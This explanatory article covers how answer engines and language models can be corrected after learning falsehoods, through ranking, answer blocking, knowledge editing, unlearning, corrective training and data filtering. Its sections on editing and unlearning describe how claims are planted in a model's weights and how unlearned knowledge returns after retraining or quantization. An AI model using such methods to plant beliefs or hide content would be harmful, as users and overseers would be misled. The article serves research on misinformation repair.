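A search company can move a fact-check up the results or move a hoax down. In *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (2026), Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues suggest that a topic may be a data void if only low-ranked or little-known sites discuss it much. This test would probably have caught the invented "September 2025" search update, but it would also flag many real subjects that large publishers ignore, such as village history.

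Better ranking isn't enough if the engine searches for the wrong thing. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* notes that results also depend on how a model words its searches and how it uses the pages it finds. In the PolitiFact experiment, Google's models rarely cited relevant pages.

Blocking or correcting individual answers is faster and can stop a falsehood the same day. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's AI summaries had answered wrongly, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Google told NPR that it had updated some of its answers, and DuckDuckGo asks users to report bad ones for it to fix. These repairs don't change the web pages or the model's weights, so the falsehood may return if someone words the question differently or asks another product that uses the same model. A block can also remove a correct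 answer along with the false one.

### When a corrected page contradicts the weights

Suppose a model's weights favour 1991 as the release year of the Casio F-91W watch, and a retrieved page gives the correct year, 1989. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from*, measures which one wins by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers after reading the page:

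$$M = \ln P(1989) - \ln P(1991)$$

If the probabilities are 60% and 30%, $M$ is about 0.7 and the model favors the page's answer. If they are 20% and 60%, $M$ is about −1.1 and the model favors the old error. Raising $M$ for every page wouldn't solve the problem, because the next page may be a hoax. In a good answer engine, $M$ is high when the page is right and low when it is wrong.

A correction that exists only on the web therefore has to override what the model learned in training each time somebody asks. It is most likely to fail when the falsehood is famous, because popular facts are harder to override. This is the main argument for changing the model's weights.

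### Knowledge editing on one fact

Knowledge editing can correct a claim as well as plant one. A common approach treats part of the model as a lookup table. The words "Casio F-91W" reach one layer as a list of numbers, $k$. The layer multiplies $k$ by its weights, $W$, and the result is another list, $v$, which steers the model towards "1991". The editing program works out a list $v^*$ that would steer it towards "1989", then makes a small change to the weights. In simplified form:

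$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{(v^* - v)\,k^{T}}{k^{T}k}$$

The input $k$ now produces the output $v^*$, but the output also changes for any other subject whose list overlaps with $k$. If a second watch has a list $k'$ and the overlap, $k^{T}k'/k^{T}k$, is 0.6, its output shifts by 60% as much, and the model may start dating that watch to 1989 as well. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT include extra terms to limit this spillover, but they can't prevent it for every subject.

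The program also needs a new answer to aim for, and an invented disease doesn't have one.

A model edited this way might give the right year and still deny that the watch was on sale in 1990. Slocum and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they planted claims by knowledge editing. The claims rarely carried over to other tasks. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) also tested edited models on negated questions, for which the new answer would be wrong. It concludes that most of the apparent success comes from shortcuts that push the model toward the new answer regardless of what the question means.

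Models that reason before they answer seem harder to edit. *CRANE* (2026), which studies reasoning models that handle both images and text, reports that changing the weights enough for a fact to carry over also breaks the model's step-by-step reasoning. Gentler methods leave the reasoning intact, but the fact doesn't carry over.

Editing methods have looked much better in research papers than they would in use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on questions that models had originally got wrong. The methods succeeded about 96% of the time under the usual scoring, but 38.5% of the time on average when the edited models had to answer as they would for a user.

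Much of the gap comes from teacher forcing. For example, one test question is whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the correct answer is Horacio Coppola. If an edited model starts with the wrong first name, the test replaces it with "Horacio" before the model predicts the next word. The model can then get "Coppola" right and earn partial credit for an answer it would not have given on its own. The usual tests also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, so they don't count any false statements that follow.

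Results for individual methods varied widely around the average, from 61% for one based on ordinary fine-tuning to 1% for one called GRACE. The models in these tests are now several generations old, and some researchers have changed their methods since. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses answers that the model writes without help as a core measure.

A company that wanted to remove every hoax on Snopes would need thousands of edits. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the success rate fell to about 10% after 1,000 edits. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), which edited medical facts, one popular method's success rate fell to nearly zero after 50 to 100 edits. Another method, AlphaEdit, still did moderately well after 100. But when Anand made 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, the model did little better than guessing on a general knowledge test.

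Anand also found damage that the usual tests don't detect. After 1,000 edits with one method, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, had the same score on the general test but was worse at deciding whether to believe documents about facts that nobody had edited. Among the quarter of decisions where it was most confident, the error rate rose from 22% to 34%. With the two methods that had done little damage to its general score, its accuracy when answering from retrieved documents fell from 59% to between 45% and 47%.

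Every question in that last test came with one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading document, so ordinary searches should suffer less. But removing a few Wikipedia hoaxes doesn't justify even part of this damage, because most of what an answer engine does is judge documents. Three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tried fell to the level of guessing on the general test while the edits still scored 100%, so a company that checked only the edited facts would have missed the drop.

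### Can a model forget a claim?

Unlearning is meant to remove a claim without replacing it. A simple version reverses ordinary training on text that contains the claim, adjusting the model's weights to make that text's words less likely. It also trains the model on other text to protect the rest of its knowledge.

A false claim that appears to have been removed from a model may only be harder to reach. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, took models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models then recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the remaining facts, which couldn't be inferred from the ones used in retraining, so the information must still have been in the weights.

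Removed knowledge can return by accident. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits (quantization) to make it cheaper to run. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that models kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge after unlearning, but had 83% of it after heavy rounding. Unlearning changes the weights only slightly, to protect everything else the model knows, and rounding erases these small changes. For example, a weight that unlearning moves from 0.52 to 0.54 still rounds to 0.5.

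Making a model forget a hoax completely may not be desirable, because a model with no information about bixonimania has no basis for rejecting the next page that describes it as real.

### Training on the truth

The remaining way to repair an existing model is to train it further on documents that give the correct account. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested how well this works. They trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then had them play a guessing game with a board of eight cities. The model can't see the board but answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers, so any change in the choice must come from the model's answers.

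Further training on unrelated text didn't remove the false capitals. In one test, answers beginning with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals worked much better, at least on direct questions. Models that had learned false capitals in place of the true ones then preferred the right capital in at least 96% of comparisons. But in the game they picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same corrective training.

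The models picked the false city on just 25 of 825 boards, so they don't seem to have been relying on the false capitals. Their yes-or-no answers were close to random. The two rounds of training seem to have damaged the models' ability to use the facts in the game at all. The result comes from one model and three runs. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, corrected models still scored 82.7%, and that mixture is probably closer to what is on the web.

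In a second experiment, Tian and Rizoiu used real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, which reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people for various reasons and charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, and one gave 13, so a search for "183" would have missed most of the false answers.

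The wording of the training text affected the answers more than the number did. When the text gave the correct number but called it "arrests for arson", 58% of answers repeated the false claim about arrests. None did when the text gave the wrong number but described charges over deliberately lit fires. So a corrective document that changes only the figure in a legend may leave the legend in place.

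Giving an AI system a fuller account of the truth seems to work better than just stating it. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), introducing a new fact through a background story helped on every dataset and with every method tested. The model also retained earlier changes fairly well as the researchers added more over five rounds. Similarly, research on the continued influence effect shows that people give up a falsehood more easily when they have another explanation, though the model may simply benefit from seeing the fact in more contexts.

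*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes training models on a small number of falsehoods labelled as false. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, warnings hardly stopped models from learning plausible claims, so the labels would have to work better than those warnings did.

### Filtering the next model's training text

A developer can also keep the claim out of the next model. Ferentinos and colleagues recommend removing extensive repetition of a scam while keeping information about it in context. The same approach would suit a hoax. If a filter removed copies of the "bixonimania" claim but kept the articles exposing it, the model would learn what the word refers to. Deleting every page containing the word would remove those articles along with the preprints.

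Filtering the training data works only for falsehoods somebody has already identified. The long-lived hoaxes on Wikipedia were the ones editors had missed, and an automatic filter would probably have missed them too. Filtering is also slow and expensive, and it does nothing for people who still use the old model.

### Can people demand a correction?

European data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people ask for false data about them to be corrected or erased. The classmate whose name Alex gave to the supposed inventor of the toaster might be able to use it. The law doesn't cover claims that aren't about a living person, such as Mencken's bathtub story.

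The privacy group noyb has filed two complaints about false statements by ChatGPT. In April 2024 it complained in Austria on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth the chatbot kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, or block it without also blocking other information about the person. In March 2025 noyb complained in Norway on behalf of a man after ChatGPT falsely said he had been convicted of murdering two of his children. The same answer correctly gave his home town and number of children.

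By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story about the Norwegian man, but noyb objected that the false information might still be inside the model. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the law requires only a correct answer or also the removal of the false claim from the model's weights, which no method can yet guarantee. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that whether a model contains personal data depends on the case.

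Austria passed the first complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, and the Irish regulator was still handling it in March 2025. In the United States, the main route is to sue for defamation, meaning harm to someone's reputation. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a case brought by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. Even a successful lawsuit might bring compensation without correcting the model.

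### A practical test of whether a correction lasts

A single correct answer is weak evidence that a repair has worked. A better test would be to ask many kinds of questions about one hoax, before and after the repair. The table uses the Alan MacMasters hoax as an example.

| Kind of question | Example | The repair fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Who invented the electric toaster? | The answer names MacMasters |
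| Reworded | Whose idea was it to make toast with electricity? | The answer names MacMasters |
| Leading | How did MacMasters come up with the toaster? | The answer accepts that he did |
| Implied consequence | Which kitchen appliances were invented in Scotland? | The list includes the toaster because of the hoax |
| True comparison | What did the Scottish inventor John Logie Baird demonstrate in 1926? | The answer no longer mentions television |

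The last row would show whether a model had started casting doubt on every Scottish inventor. Scoring should also cover each part of the story separately, as the bushfire experiment suggests, because an answer that drops the name but credits "an Edinburgh engineer in 1893" still repeats most of the hoax.

Testers should ask every question with search on and with search off. If the hoax appears only with search off, it is in the model's weights, and accurate search results are keeping it out of the answer. If it appears only with search on, the problem is in the pages or their ranking.

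They should also repeat the questions. If an engine gives the false answer 5% of the time, the chance that it never appears in ten tries is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. It takes 59 tries to bring that chance below 5%, and more if the answers tend to repeat one another. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* shows that this is practical. Its team put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, which is 70 tries per question. Most answers were reliable, but some models presented outdated information as current, and one stopped giving an answer that had been coherent before.

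A sensible test would show the company only half of the questions. Microsoft's response to NPR made those particular searches safe, but we can't tell from it whether Bing would handle reworded versions any better. Questions the company has never seen can show whether it fixed the system's answers on the whole subject or only on the questions it was shown.

The next model should be asked the same questions as soon as it comes out. Edits to the old weights don't carry over to a model trained from scratch, and the company may not think to renew a block on an answer that has stopped causing trouble. The new model will have been trained on whatever was online when the company collected the text, including any pages that still credit MacMasters with inventing the toaster.
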